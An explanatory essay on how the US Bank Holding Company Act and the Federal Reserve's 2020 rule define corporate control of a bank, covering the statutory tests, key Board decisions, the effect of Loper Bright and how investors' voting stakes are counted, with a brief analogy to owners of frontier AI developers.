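# How US bank law defines "control" of a company, and whether its tests would fit the owners of frontier AI developers

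## What follows when a company controls a bank

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 (the Act), a company that controls a bank is a bank holding company. It need not take deposits or make loans itself, and it may be a shell that owns only the stock of one small bank or a large firm with many other interests. A company can have control in the legal sense with far less than half of a bank's shares. Once it has control, the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System (the Board), which administers the Act, supervises the company as well as the bank. A company with an ordinary commercial business generally has to give up either that business or the bank.

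### Why Congress regulated owners as well as banks

Banks were already heavily regulated before 1956, but an owner could use several banks to do what a single bank could not. Mahon's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* recounts that state and federal law restricted branching (one bank running several offices), partly from fear that big-city banks would take over small-town business and concentrate financial power. A holding company could buy separate banks in several states and run them much like branches without breaking these laws, because each remained an independent bank on paper.

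Holding companies could also own manufacturers, transport firms and shops. This raised two worries, which Mahon traces to a 1930 collection of articles on the subject. A holding company might use its bank's deposits to lend to its other businesses, an advantage their competitors lacked. Or it might use its influence over loans to coax borrowers into buying from those businesses. In either case the pressure comes from the owner, whom a rule addressed only to the bank would not cover.

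*How the Bank Holding Company Act helped shape modern banking consolidation* (2026), from the free-market advocacy group CEI, gives a less flattering history of the law. It stresses that rival firms often pushed for regulation that could help them compete, and that disputes over Transamerica, a large banking organization, built momentum for the Act. Both accounts can be true, since the self-interest of some supporters doesn't make the worry about sister businesses false.

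The 1956 version of the Act covered only companies with two or more banks. By Mahon's account, including one-bank holding companies would have made the law nearly impossible to pass, because so many of them owned stakes in other kinds of business. Congress extended the Act to one-bank holding companies in 1970. The same amendments added an open-ended test of control, "controlling influence", to the Act's two numerical tests, because a company could keep its investment below both numbers and still direct the bank's management.

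When the Board rewrote its regulations on control, it named the two purposes of the Act that had guided its reading of the word. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the final rule that the Board issued in January 2020 (the 2020 rule), gives them as follows:

- Companies that acquire control of banks should have the financial strength and managerial ability to exercise that control in a safe and sound manner.
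- Banking should stay separate from commerce, which means keeping companies with commercial interests from controlling banks and restricting the nonbank business of companies that do control them.

These purposes exclude different owners. A badly run finance company lacks the required strength and ability. A rich, well-managed supermarket chain has both, but the Act still bars it from owning a bank because of its line of business.

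### What control brings with it

The *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, as reproduced by the Federal Reserve, prohibits any action that makes a company a bank holding company without the Federal Reserve Board's prior approval. The Board must weigh the financial and managerial resources of the company and the bank, including the "competence, experience, and integrity" of officers, directors and principal shareholders. It also considers competition, the needs of the community, defences against money laundering and risks to the stability of the financial system. The Board must refuse approval if the company does not give adequate assurances that it will supply information about itself and its affiliates.

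After approval, the company registers with the Board, which continues to supervise it. The Board may require reports under oath on the company's finances, risk management and dealings with the bank, and may send examiners into the company and each of its subsidiaries. The holding company must also meet capital requirements, which set how much of its funding must come from its owners rather than from borrowing, and liquidity requirements, which concern its ability to raise cash at short notice.

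The company must also be a "source of financial strength" for the bank. The U.S. Code's *Source of strength* (2010) defines this as the ability to give the bank financial assistance if it falls into financial distress. An ordinary shareholder in a failing company can lose only what it paid for its shares, whereas regulators require a bank holding company to be able to put in more money.

For a commercial company, the limit on nonbank business is usually decisive. A new bank holding company has two years to give up its nonbank activities and its shares in nonbank companies. The Board may extend that period one year at a time, up to a total of five years. The company may still hold up to 5 percent of the voting shares of any company, and it may own businesses that the Board had found, before a 1999 reform, to be closely related to banking. Since that reform, holding companies that are well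 capitalized and well managed can also elect a status that lets them enter securities, insurance and other financial businesses. None of these exceptions lets a bank holding company start making cars or running supermarkets as an ordinary line of business.

Finally, the law limits dealings between the bank and its affiliates, meaning its parent and the other companies under the same control. The Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002) gives two reasons for these limits: to protect the bank against losses in such dealings, and to limit its ability to pass on the subsidy it receives from the federal safety net. Deposit insurance, the familiar part of that net, lets a bank raise money more cheaply than an ordinary firm, and a parent company would like to share in the saving.

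The federal regulation *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* (eCFR, 2002) caps a bank's loans to an affiliate, purchases of its assets, guarantees on its behalf and similar dealings. The cap is 10 percent of the bank's capital and surplus for any one affiliate and 20 percent for all affiliates together. A bank with $2 billion of capital and surplus can therefore have at most $200 million of such dealings outstanding with its parent and $400 million with the whole group. Its loans to affiliates also need collateral. A $100 million loan to the parent requires $100 million of Treasury securities, or $130 million of collateral if the parent offers stock or real estate. The caps fairly directly address the old worry that deposits would fund sister businesses.

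The Act provides for civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation. For a knowing violation, a court can impose up to a year in prison and fines of up to $100,000 a day. If the violator meant to deceive, defraud or profit significantly, the maximums rise to five years and $1 million a day.

### Why a technology company would redesign its investment

Suppose a software company with $40 billion in yearly revenue wants a close partnership with a bank worth $500 million, and plans to buy 30 percent of the bank's voting shares for $150 million. That stake is above the Act's 25 percent threshold, so the company would control the bank. It would need the Board's approval, and would have to let examiners inspect its own finances and support the bank financially in a crisis. It would also have at most five years to give up either the software business or control of the bank. The company's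 directors would almost certainly reject those terms for a $150 million investment.

So the company changes the deal. It buys a smaller stake, takes part of its investment in non-voting shares, or gives up the seats and veto rights it had asked for. When the Federal Reserve (2019) proposed the new rule, it observed that investors who want to avoid the burdens of holding company status "typically structure their investments to avoid the statutory definition of control". *Key Takeaways for Investors From the Federal Reserve's Final "Control" Rule* (Stern, Callen and colleagues, 2020) adds that formal proceedings over controlling influence are rare. Investors and banks treat the Board's published presumptions as bright lines and consult its staff. The definition therefore mostly affects deals that no regulator ever rules on. The size of that effect depends on how burdensome holding company status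 is, since a company would have little reason to redesign a $150 million purchase if the status only required filling in a form.

The same definition applies when a bank holding company is the buyer. If it invests in a start-up and the Board regards the stake as control, the limits on nonbank business can apply to the start-up. Several commenters on the 2020 rule complained that low thresholds would discourage banking organizations from investing in young technology companies. Stern and colleagues also expected the rule to limit stakes of 5 percent or more in start-ups, particularly when the investor wants the start-up's technology or services.

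A commercial company can also avoid becoming a bank holding company by buying a lender that the Act does not define as a "bank". The definition excludes certain industrial loan companies, which are state-chartered lenders that can carry federal deposit insurance. For example, an industrial loan company that meets the Act's other conditions is excluded if it does not accept demand deposits that customers can withdraw by check. A commercial company still needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to control one. Even a law that defines control carefully can therefore be avoided if its definition of the controlled company leaves some companies out.

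### Shares, stakes and presumptions

In the tests below, the "investor" is the company that may have control, and the "target" is the company it may control.

A company can divide its shares into classes, each with its own rights. In a typical arrangement, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders keep Class B shares with ten votes each. The company may also issue preferred shares, which receive dividends first but often carry no vote for directors. The Act measures an investor's holding within each class as well as across the whole company.

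A voting share (the Act's wider term is "voting security") lets its holder vote for directors or gives an equivalent power over the company. Under the 2020 rule, a share that is essentially a passive investment still counts as nonvoting if its holders can vote only on matters that would significantly damage their rights, such as a change in the terms of the share.

A minority stake is a holding with less than half the votes, and its power depends on who holds the rest. An investor with 20 percent can lose every vote to a single owner with 60 percent. But if thousands of small holders own the other 80 percent, and only 60 percent of their shares are voted, the votes cast come to 68 percent of the total (20 plus 48), and a majority is anything over 34. The investor then needs a little more than 14 of the remaining 48, or about three in ten of the other votes cast, and may well get them with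 little effort.

A presumption is a conclusion that a decision-maker draws from certain facts without direct proof, and it is rebuttable if the other side may show that it is wrong. The eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, a regulation under a different statute, the Change in Bank Control Act, gives an example. The Board presumes that a buyer acquires control if it ends up with 10 percent or more of a class of voting shares and either the bank's securities are registered under the federal securities laws or no one else holds a larger share of that class. The presumption would apply to an investor that buys 12 percent of a bank holding company whose stock is registered in this way, even if the founding family keeps 55 percent. But the investor may argue, in writing or at an informal conference if appropriate, that the family can outvote it on everything. If the Board agrees that the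 purchase will not result in control, the investor need not file the prior notice.

Under the Act, an investor that holds less than 5 percent of every class of a company's voting shares is presumed not to control it. The 2020 rule adds presumptions of control that combine the size of an investor's voting stake with its board seats, contract rights and business dealings with the company.

### Companies, individuals and one-time notices

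The Act applies to companies, not individuals. It defines a company as a corporation, partnership, business trust, association or similar organization, or a trust that can last for generations. It excludes corporations in which the United States or a state owns most of the shares, and certain family partnerships. A car dealer who personally buys 60 percent of a local bank therefore does not become a bank holding company and can keep the dealership, although a corporation with the same two holdings could not.

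Some bank law still applies to the dealer. Under the affiliate rules in the eCFR, companies controlled by a bank's controlling shareholder count as affiliates, so the caps on lending would cover the dealership. But the Act's separation of banking from commerce applies only to companies. The parallel statute for savings institutions, the Home Owners' Loan Act (HOLA), defines control very similarly, but refers to a "person", which includes individuals as well as companies.

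Individuals who buy control of a bank generally come under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, which has a much lighter effect than the Bank Holding Company Act. *Change in Bank Control*, a 1979 Federal Reserve policy statement, describes the procedure. Anyone who wants to acquire control of an insured bank or a bank holding company must give the regulator 60 days' written notice. The regulator reviews the buyer's finances, competence, experience and integrity, and the effect on competition. The purchase can go ahead after the 60 days unless the regulator disapproves it or extends the period. Purchases that already need the Board's approval under the Bank Holding Company Act are exempt.

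Under both the Change in Bank Control Act and the Bank Holding Company Act, regulators screen the buyer beforehand and ask some of the same questions about fitness. Once the notice period has run, the Change in Bank Control Act does not make the buyer a supervised company or restrict its other business. A bank holding company, by contrast, is subject to examinations, capital rules and limits on its business for as long as it has control. Some commenters on the 2020 rule cited this difference in arguing against a single definition of control for all of bank law. The Federal Reserve kept the definitions separate, reasoning that the laws address different concerns, but left room to align them later. Keeping them separate seems right, because a threshold that is reasonable for a 60-day notice may be much too low for a lasting status that can force a company to give up its main business.

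The Federal Reserve Board can find that an owner controls a bank before the owner has misused it. The Board quotes a 1997 appeals court decision that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". A majority owner's shareholding is enough to show that potential. The hard cases are investors with 8, 15 or 24 percent who also have a seat on the board of directors, a veto over new lines of business or a contract that the target depends on. A law on who may own or control a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, would face the same difficulty of telling, before any harm is done, whether an owner without a majority can steer the company.

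## The three tests in the statute

The Act defines control in one short paragraph, 12 U.S.C. 1841(a)(2). In the text that the Federal Reserve publishes, a company controls a bank, or any other company, if it meets any one of three tests:

- It owns or controls at least a quarter of any class of the target's voting securities, or has the power to vote that much, whether directly, indirectly or through other persons.
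- It controls "in any manner" the election of a majority of the target's directors or trustees.
- The Board determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that the company "directly or indirectly exercises a controlling influence" over the target's management or policies.

The 25 percent test depends only on the percentage of voting shares a company holds. Suppose a bank has 1 million voting shares, all of one class. A company with 250,000 shares controls the bank even if one family owns the other 750,000 and outvotes it every year, but with one share fewer it would not meet the test, even if the other shareholders never voted. Where a bank has several classes of voting shares, a quarter of any one class is enough, even the smallest.

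The director-election test depends on who picks the directors, however that power arises. An investor with 10 percent of the votes meets the test if a shareholder agreement lets the investor name five of nine directors. An investor who can name only four does not meet it, although those four, if they vote together, need just one more vote for a majority.

A company that meets either of these tests has control without any ruling. Under the controlling influence test, however, the Board's finding is part of the definition. If a company runs a bank in practice with 15 percent of the votes and a minority of the directors, it has no control in law until the Board has given notice, offered a hearing and made the finding.

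Under the Act, a company that holds less than 5 percent of every class of voting securities is presumed not to have control in a controlling influence proceeding. In any other proceeding under the Act, it cannot be held to have had control at a time when its holdings were below that level, unless the Board had already found a controlling influence. A company that owns no voting shares but has a contract to name five of nine directors seems to meet the director-election test. But unless the contract right itself counts as a voting security, the Board could find control only by going through a controlling influence proceeding and overcoming the presumption.

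In the bank with 1 million shares, an investor with fewer than 50,000 shares is presumed not to control the bank, and one with 250,000 or more does control it. Between those thresholds, the percentage alone doesn't determine control. In its 2020 rule, the Federal Reserve sensibly inferred that a stake near 25 percent is more likely to bring control than one near 5 percent, but that gives little guidance to an investor with 15 percent.

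### From two numbers to an open-ended test

The 1956 definition covered a company that held 25 percent or more of the voting shares of each of two or more banks, or that controlled the election of most directors at each of two or more. Until 1966, a further provision covered shares held in trust. The definition had no open-ended test. A company could therefore own 60 percent of one bank and 24 percent of nine others and stay outside the Act, as long as it did not control the election of most directors at any of the nine.

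The 1970 amendments closed most of that gap. They extended the law to owners of a single bank, added the controlling influence test, and replaced "voting shares" with "any class of voting securities". The Federal Reserve quotes the 1969 hearings, where the concern was an owner's "power directly or indirectly to direct or cause the direction" of a bank's management or policies.

Congress put the new test into the Act twice, in different words. In the definition of "control", which decides whether an owner is a bank holding company, the test covers an owner that "exercises" a controlling influence. In the definition of "subsidiary", which decides which companies belong to a bank holding company, it covers any company over which the holding company "has the power" to exercise a controlling influence. In its *Comment Letter on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), which urged the Board to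 adopt a narrower test, the law firm Davis Polk found nothing in the legislative history to explain the difference.

Congress had already used the phrase "controlling influence" in the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which regulated the owners of power and gas companies, and in the Investment Company Act of 1940. According to the Federal Reserve, a federal appeals court held in *Detroit Edison v. SEC* (1941), a case under the utility law, that those with a controlling influence need not "be able to carry their point", and that the influence can be effective without fully achieving its purpose. The Securities and Exchange Commission went further in a 1948 decision that Davis Polk quotes, holding that it was enough "if the power exists in a latent form".

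The drafters of 1970 probably borrowed the phrase from these laws, since the wording is nearly identical. It is much less clear whether they also meant to adopt the broad reading. Davis Polk points out that the legislative history never mentions the utility law or the cases under it. The Board rejected the broad reading in 1977.

### Patagonia, where the company wanted to be in control

Patagonia Corporation argued that it had controlled a savings and loan association called Pima, whereas investors usually argue that they do not control a bank. The 1970 amendments had brought Patagonia under the Act as the owner of a single bank. Owners of a single bank could keep a nonbank business if they had been engaged in it, directly or through a subsidiary, on June 30, 1968. Patagonia had since come to own all of Pima, but on that date it held only 20.005 percent of the stock and three of the 15 board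 seats. It met neither numerical test, so it had to show a controlling influence. It cited the securities and utility cases to argue that unused power was enough.

The Board disagreed, and the Federal Reserve's *Determination made that Patagonia Corporation is not indefinitely grandfathered* (1977) announced the outcome. Davis Polk quotes passages from the order in which the Board explained why it set the older cases aside. The test in securities law is whether a company has enough influence over another that investors or consumers should get information and other protections. In the Board's view, the Bank Holding Company Act requires a good deal more involvement, enough that the company is effectively engaged in the other's business. The Board found no direct evidence that Patagonia "actually exercised a controlling influence over Pima". It also dismissed the difference between "exercises"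 and "has the power to exercise" as possibly "primarily semantic", since the sponsors of both provisions had meant them to cover actual control.

*Patagonia* supports a narrow test, but somewhat less strongly than it appears to, because the company was claiming an exemption. A narrow reading of control therefore limited the mixing of banking with other business, whereas it allows more mixing in the usual case, where an investor denies having control. The Board may have been more willing to demand proof of actual influence because doing so kept an exemption narrow.

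The Board ruled similarly five years later in a case without that complication. Cavendes, a Venezuelan company, was buying 24.99 percent of Florida National Banks, just below the 25 percent threshold. The purchase would make it the largest shareholder, and it planned to seek seats on the board of directors. It had already fought management in court and tried to rally other shareholders. Florida National asked the Board to find a controlling influence, which would have forced Cavendes to seek approval. According to Davis Polk, the Board refused. It accepted that Cavendes had tried to influence management, but the attempts had failed, and the Board saw the need to sue as a sign that Cavendes had no controlling influence.

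If that is the test, a hostile investor with 24.99 percent is less likely to be found in control than a friendly one with 12 percent whose advice management follows. That makes sense for identifying who runs the bank today, but it works less well for screening owners before they can run it, because Cavendes might have won the next dispute with management.

### The Board changes the verb

The Board's first regulation on the controlling influence test, issued in 1971, used the statutory word "exercises". In 1983 the Board proposed a definition that covered both exercising a controlling influence and having the power to exercise one. Some commenters objected that the Act's definition of control mentioned only exercise. The final 1984 regulation went further than the proposal by dropping "exercising" and keeping only the "power to exercise".

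In the explanation that Davis Polk reproduces, the Board described the debate as largely semantic and cited *Patagonia* in support. That is hard to accept, because *Patagonia* treated the two phrases as equivalent but gave both the narrower meaning. The Board's better reason was that it has to judge a transaction in advance, and so must be able to ask whether the purchase would enable the buyer to exercise a controlling influence.

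The change matters for an investor with 20 percent of the votes, two of ten directors and an unused contractual veto over new lines of business. If an investor must exercise its power to have control, the Board needs evidence that it has steered the bank, perhaps by threatening to use the veto, but if having the power is enough, the Board can rely on the contract and the shareholding.

### Forty years of case-by-case rulings

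The Board issued a small set of presumptions of control in 1971 as guidance on how it would apply the test. It changed them slightly in 1984 and then left them largely unchanged until 2020. It also issued two policy statements, which it summarized when it proposed the new rule in 2019.

The Board's 1982 statement addressed minority investments in out-of-state banks. Interstate banking laws prevented many mergers, so a bank holding company would buy a minority stake in an out-of-state bank and sign an agreement to merge if the laws changed. Some buyers also obtained "lock-up" terms that stopped anyone else from acquiring the bank without their permission. The Board declined to set rigid rules for such deals, but it warned that contract terms such as a ban on new banking activities without the investor's approval, or a duty to consult the investor extensively on financial matters, would probably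 amount to a controlling influence.

The 2008 statement was more permissive about directors. A minority investor could generally have one representative on the bank's board, but that person could not chair the board or a committee. Representatives could fill up to a quarter of the seats on a committee, provided the committee could not make or block major policy decisions. The statement required the investor's business dealings with the bank to be "quantitatively limited and qualitatively nonmaterial" but set no figure.

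The staff had numerical limits, but investors could learn them only in private. The Board generally required noncontrolling investors to make written promises called passivity commitments. Davis Polk had seen some that capped an investor's business with the bank at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent of the bank's revenues. One limited it to a single deposit of $500,000, and others set no numerical limit. For a bank with $40 million in revenue, a services contract worth $800,000 a year would exceed a 1.5 percent cap ($600,000) but not a 2.5 percent cap ($1 million). An investor reading only the 2008 statement could not have known which cap would apply.

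Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve Proposes Significant Revisions to Regulatory Control Rules* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, describes a body of law built mainly from staff opinions on individual deals, many of which the staff never published or even wrote down. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve Board's Vice Chair for Supervision, called the process "Delphic and hermetic" in a Federal Reserve press release (2019). His *Opening Statement on Proposal to Revise the Board's Control Rules* (2019) added that most of the doctrines had never gone through public comment. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve Signals Long-Overdue Re-examination of BHC Act Control Framework* quotes an earlier speech in which Quarles complained that investors could discover some of the standards only by "supplication to someone who has spent a long apprenticeship" in interpreting the Fed.

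A few commenters told the Board that the existing standards worked well and that the new rule might weaken them. They had a point, because an investor cannot easily design a deal to sit just under a limit it doesn't know. But a law firm that had handled dozens of these deals knew roughly where the limits were, while a small bank looking for its first outside investor probably did not.

### Actual or potential control

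The Board's proposal to write its practice into a regulation reopened the argument over the verb "exercises". Davis Polk argued that Congress had wanted a test of actual control, and it had good quotations to support this. James Robertson, the Board's Vice Chairman in 1969, told a House committee that the test would give the Board "the power to determine actual control, on the basis of pragmatism". When a congressman asked how the Board would judge a company with less than 25 percent, Robertson said it would need a hearing record showing "that there was in reality control". Thomas Ashley, who introduced the provision, and Wright Patman, who chaired the House banking committee, also spoke of "actual control".

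Opponents of this reading argued that "controlling influence" should include power short of command. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones beside it, and the Act treats a holder of 25 percent as controlling a bank even though such a holder usually cannot dictate to it. Davis Polk replied that the director-election test supports the opposite reading, because a company that can choose most of the directors does have command.

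Davis Polk's reply may concede more than the firm intended, because a company that can choose most of the directors has control under the Act even if it has never replaced one. "Actual control" in this sense is therefore itself a kind of power. The argument mixes two disputes, one over whether the influence must be decisive or only important, and another over whether the investor must have used it. The 1969 testimony supports Davis Polk mostly on the first, and the firm's best evidence on the second is the verb in the statute.

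Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group that favors stricter financial regulation, attacked the proposal from the opposite side. Its *Letter to Federal Reserve on Bank Ownership and Control* (2019) argued that the proposal loosened the criteria for control.

The Federal Reserve kept its position in the final rule. It said that its practice was consistent with the statute, the legislative history and the case law, and that a controlling influence had never required "complete domination or absolute control". Davis Polk had not claimed that a controlling influence required this, and the Federal Reserve did not explain why the word "exercises" should cover power that an investor has never used.

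It cited two decisions, but neither gives its view much support. It relied on *Patagonia* for the idea that an investor can have a controlling influence without being able to determine the outcome. But the words it quoted come from *Detroit Edison*, and in *Patagonia* they were part of the argument the Board rejected.

The Board's "mere potential" phrase comes from the second decision, *Interamericas Investments, Ltd. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (Barksdale 1997), a federal appeals court opinion about a secret takeover. In 1985 a group of mostly Mexican investors set out to buy a small bank in Conroe, Texas. Their lawyer, Robert Rice, told them that the Board would not approve foreign control, so they formed a Cayman Islands company, Interamericas, and recruited local residents to hold the bank's shares on its behalf. The residents paid with loans from a Houston bank,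 fully secured by certificates of deposit that the investors funded. A voting trust let Rice vote the shares. The notice to the bank's regulator named Rice and the residents, who ended up with about 80 percent of the shares, but did not mention Interamericas.

The Board fined Interamericas $1 million and Peter Ulrich, who helped organize the scheme, $10,000. Interamericas had made about $6.6 million on the eventual sale. Interamericas and Ulrich argued in court that they had lacked control in the later years, because a 1988 agreement had placed Rice's shares in escrow and barred Rice and Ulrich from voting them until the Board approved a transfer. The court rejected this argument because Rice could act only with Ulrich's approval, Ulrich could waive the condition that regulators approve the transfer, and together the two men could exercise any power that remained.

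The opinion uses the phrase "mere potential" directly after quoting the 25 percent test. That test expressly covers "power to vote", so the phrase is clearly right as applied to it. Interamericas and Ulrich also argued that the Board had failed to prove a controlling influence, but the court said it did not need to decide that question. *Interamericas* is therefore good authority that unused votes count toward 25 percent and that an owner can't hide them behind nominees or an escrow agreement, but it leaves open what "exercises" means.

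The Board's most convincing argument is the one it made in 1984, that it must be able to rule on a purchase beforehand. A company needs approval before it becomes a bank holding company, and a regulator can't observe influence that doesn't exist yet. But this shows only that the Board must sometimes predict. It could predict whether a buyer will steer the bank, which is harder to show than that the buyer could.

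### The end of judicial deference

For decades a court reviewing this dispute would probably have sided with the Board. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Barksdale applied *Chevron* in *Interamericas* on a different point, accepting the Board's view that unlawful control of a bank is a continuing violation, which meant the five-year limit on penalties had not run out.

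The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now use independent judgment to decide what a federal statute means. They can still consider an agency's view. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) describes an older line of cases in which courts use that view as a guide, because of the agency's experience, but aren't bound by it. The ruling also doesn't apply to factual findings. American Banker's *Five ways the Chevron deference's demise will reshape bank regulation* reports that Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, expected no major immediate effect on the banking agencies' rulemaking.

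Whether "exercises" covers unused power, though, is a question about the meaning of a statute, and a judge would now decide it without deferring to the Board. The judge would give some weight to the Board's experience, but courts give more weight to a view that an agency has held consistently, and the Board's view has changed. It wrote "exercises" in 1971, required actual control in 1977 and switched to "power to exercise" in 1984.

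The Board has a stronger legal position when it decides how much influence is controlling. Under the Act, an investor has a controlling influence when "the Board determines" that it does, and UNC School of Law's *A World Turned Upside Down* (2025), a teaching outline, lists Congress's delegation of authority among the things that *Loper Bright* left alone. Whether 18 percent of the votes, two directors and a large supply contract amount to a controlling influence is largely a judgment about facts, the kind Congress gave the Board. A challenger could fairly respond that this authority lets the Board find that a company "exercises" a controlling influence, but doesn't let it replace that verb with another.

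The 1984 regulation could still be challenged despite its age. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, decided a few days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court held that the six-year period for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation first injures the party suing. Bloomberg Law's *Bank Regulators to Lean on Enforcement as High Court Hits Rules* (2024) concluded that the decision exposed many existing rules to new lawsuits. A company first harmed by the 1984 definition in 2025 could therefore sue as late as 2031. It would need a strong motive, since most investors would rather adjust a deal than spend years litigating against the Board. If the company won, the 25 percent and director-election tests would still stand, but for investors who met neither test, the Board would have to show that the investor was steering the bank, or at least was about to.

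## Counting an investor's stake

The 25 percent test, the Act's presumption below 5 percent and the tiers of the 2020 rule all start from the percentage of a class of voting securities that an investor controls. That percentage can be very different from the percentage held in the investor's name, because it depends on which securities carry votes, how the target divides them into classes, what the investor could still acquire, and whose shares count as the investor's own. The 2020 rule also measures total equity, which covers investors who put in a lot of money but take few votes or none.

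### Voting and nonvoting securities

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a share that carries no vote for directors is still a voting security if its holder can vote on or direct the company's operations or other significant policies. The share's name doesn't affect its classification, so preferred stock that elects one director out of nine is a voting security, and common stock without a vote can be a nonvoting one.

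Under the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule, a nonvoting security may carry defensive votes on changes to its own terms, on issuing senior securities (which would rank ahead of it), on dissolving the company, and on paying dividends while preferred dividends are in arrears. Statutes customarily provide votes of this type. A vote on whether a bank may open a mortgage business would not qualify, because it concerns the bank's policy rather than the rights attached to the share.

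The rule adapts this for partnerships, where a general partner runs the business and limited partners mostly supply money. Limited partners' interests still count as nonvoting if they can vote to remove a general partner for cause, to replace one who has been removed or become incapacitated, and to continue or dissolve the partnership after a removal. The rule doesn't list a right to remove the general partner without cause among these permitted votes. Some commenters wanted the Board to declare all limited partnership interests nonvoting, along with certain trust and real estate fund interests, but the Board refused in order to prevent evasion.

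### Share count, vote count and class

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, shares with different names or dividend rights belong to the same class if they vote together on everything except matters that affect only their own rights. An investor's percentage of that class is its fraction of the shares or its fraction of the votes, whichever is greater.

A bank might have 900 Class A shares with one vote each and 100 Class B shares with ten votes each. Holders of both vote together for all the directors, so the shares form a single class of 1,000 shares with 1,900 votes.

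| Investor's holding | Fraction of shares | Fraction of votes | Percentage that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Class A shares | 25% | 13.2% | 25% |
| 25 Class B shares | 2.5% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Each investor has 250 votes, but only the holder of Class A shares controls the bank under the 25 percent test. Commenters asked the Federal Reserve Board to count votes alone. The Board replied that the Act's text, its history and the Board's precedents support both counts, and that using both prevents evasion through shares with unequal votes. Preventing evasion is a good reason to count votes, since the share count alone would put the second investor's stake at only 2.5 percent. It is a weaker reason to count shares, because that count exaggerates the power of someone who holds many shares with few votes. The Act's wording supports the share count better, since it refers to 25 percent of a class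 of "voting securities", not of its votes.

If the two groups of shares elect different directors, they are separate classes. Suppose a bank has 10 million Class A shares that elect six directors and 400,000 Class B shares that elect the other three. An investor with 100,000 Class B shares holds less than 1 percent of all the shares and can't elect anyone alone. But it legally controls the bank because it holds 25 percent of one class. Counting by class can only make the test stricter, because an investor with less than 25 percent of every class also has less than 25 percent of all the shares.

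### Options, warrants and convertible instruments

An option or warrant is a right to buy shares on set terms, and a convertible instrument lets its holder exchange it for shares. The 2020 rule applies look-through to all of them, treating the investor as if it already held the shares it could obtain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control over securities* includes those shares in both the numerator and the denominator of the investor's percentage, and leaves out shares that other people could obtain.

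Suppose a bank has 100 voting shares outstanding, and an investor owns 4 of them and has warrants for 6 more. The investor's stake is (4 + 6) ÷ (100 + 6), or 10/106, which is 9.4 percent. Without the warrants, the stake would be below 5 percent, where the Act presumes no control. With them, it is in the 5 percent tier and close to the next one.

If someone else holds warrants for 20 shares, counting those shares would lower the investor's stake to 10/126, or 7.9 percent. The rule leaves them out because the other holder may never exercise the warrants. The only exception is when an instrument's terms require the other holders' shares to be issued before the investor can get its own.

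If the number of shares an investor can obtain varies, the investor's stake is calculated using the maximum. Consider a bank with 1 million voting shares and an investor with a $1 million note that converts at the market price, but never below $10 a share. At today's price of $40, the note would convert into 25,000 shares, a stake of 2.4 percent. At $10, it would convert into 100,000 shares, or 9.1 percent, so the investor's stake is 9.1 percent from the first day. Without the $10 floor, there would be no maximum, so an investor who wants to stay noncontrolling needs a price floor or a cap on the number of shares in the contract.

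Many commenters thought this overstated an investor's power. They suggested counting an option only if the holder could exercise it within 60 days, or if it was "in the money", meaning that the shares were worth more than the exercise price. Others wanted to leave out rights that depended on a remote event. The Federal Reserve answered that, under an in-the-money test, a rise in the share price could turn a noncontrolling investor into a controlling one overnight, with no chance to apply for the prior approval that the Act requires. It also saw no practical way to measure how remote an event is. The first answer is persuasive because, although look-through often gives too high a figure, the investor can work it out before signing and it doesn't change with the market.

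The rule does make exceptions for some rights to obtain shares:

- An agreement to buy shares does not count until the purchase closes, which leaves time for regulatory approval and for checking the target's books.
- A right to buy newly issued shares, or to convert nonvoting shares into voting ones, does not count if it only lets the investor keep the percentage it already has.
- Preferred stock whose holders can vote on directors only after six or more quarters of unpaid dividends does not count as voting until that right is active.
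- An instrument does not count if it can never become a voting share in the hands of the investor or its affiliates, and can become one only after certain kinds of sale.

The last exception is the most useful to a large investor. The Code of Federal Regulations allows four kinds of sale: a widespread public distribution, a transfer back to the issuing company, a transfer in which no buyer or group of associated buyers receives 2 percent or more of any voting class, and a transfer to someone who would already control more than half of every voting class. An investor whose nonvoting shares would convert into 20 percent of the votes therefore can't sell them all privately to one ally, unless that ally would already have such a majority. To sell them under the 2 percent limit, the investor would need at least eleven unconnected buyers.

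That restriction matters because a shareholder who can't vote its shares may still have power if it can choose who will get to vote them. Without limits on the sale, the holder of a block of convertible shares could sell it to a hostile bidder, so management would have reason to stay on good terms with that holder.

### Whose shares count

Under the 2020 rule, an investor controls a share if it owns the share, can vote it or can dispose of it. It also controls every share that its subsidiaries control. The Board can set an investor's stake higher or lower than the calculated figure based on the facts of a case, but the Federal Reserve says this power is meant for rare circumstances.

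Once an investor has 5 percent of any voting class, it must also count the target's securities held by its own senior managers, directors and controlling shareholders, and by their immediate families. Suppose a company owns 4.9 percent of a bank, the company's chief executive owns 9 percent and the spouse of one of its directors owns 11 percent. Only the company's own 4.9 percent counts toward its stake. If it buys another 0.1 percent, the other holdings count too, so its stake becomes 25 percent and it controls the bank.

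The Board attributes managers' shares to their company because the company and its managers are well placed to vote as a bloc. But when the managers hold a majority by themselves, the Board regards them as in control and the company as unimportant. So it doesn't attribute shares if the company has less than 15 percent of each voting class and the associated individuals have at least 50 percent of each. A company that owns 6 percent is treated as having 51 percent if its directors own 45 percent, but only 6 percent if they own 50 percent. The car dealer who personally owns most of a local bank can therefore let the dealership hold a small stake without the dealer's own shares being added to it.

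Agreements between shareholders can have the same effect as family ties. If an investor has an agreement that restricts another holder's rights over its shares "in any manner", the investor controls those shares too. For example, an investor with 4 percent might get the bank's founder, who has 22 percent, to promise not to sell without the investor's consent. The investor then controls 26 percent. The founder still controls the 22 percent, because two people can control the same share.

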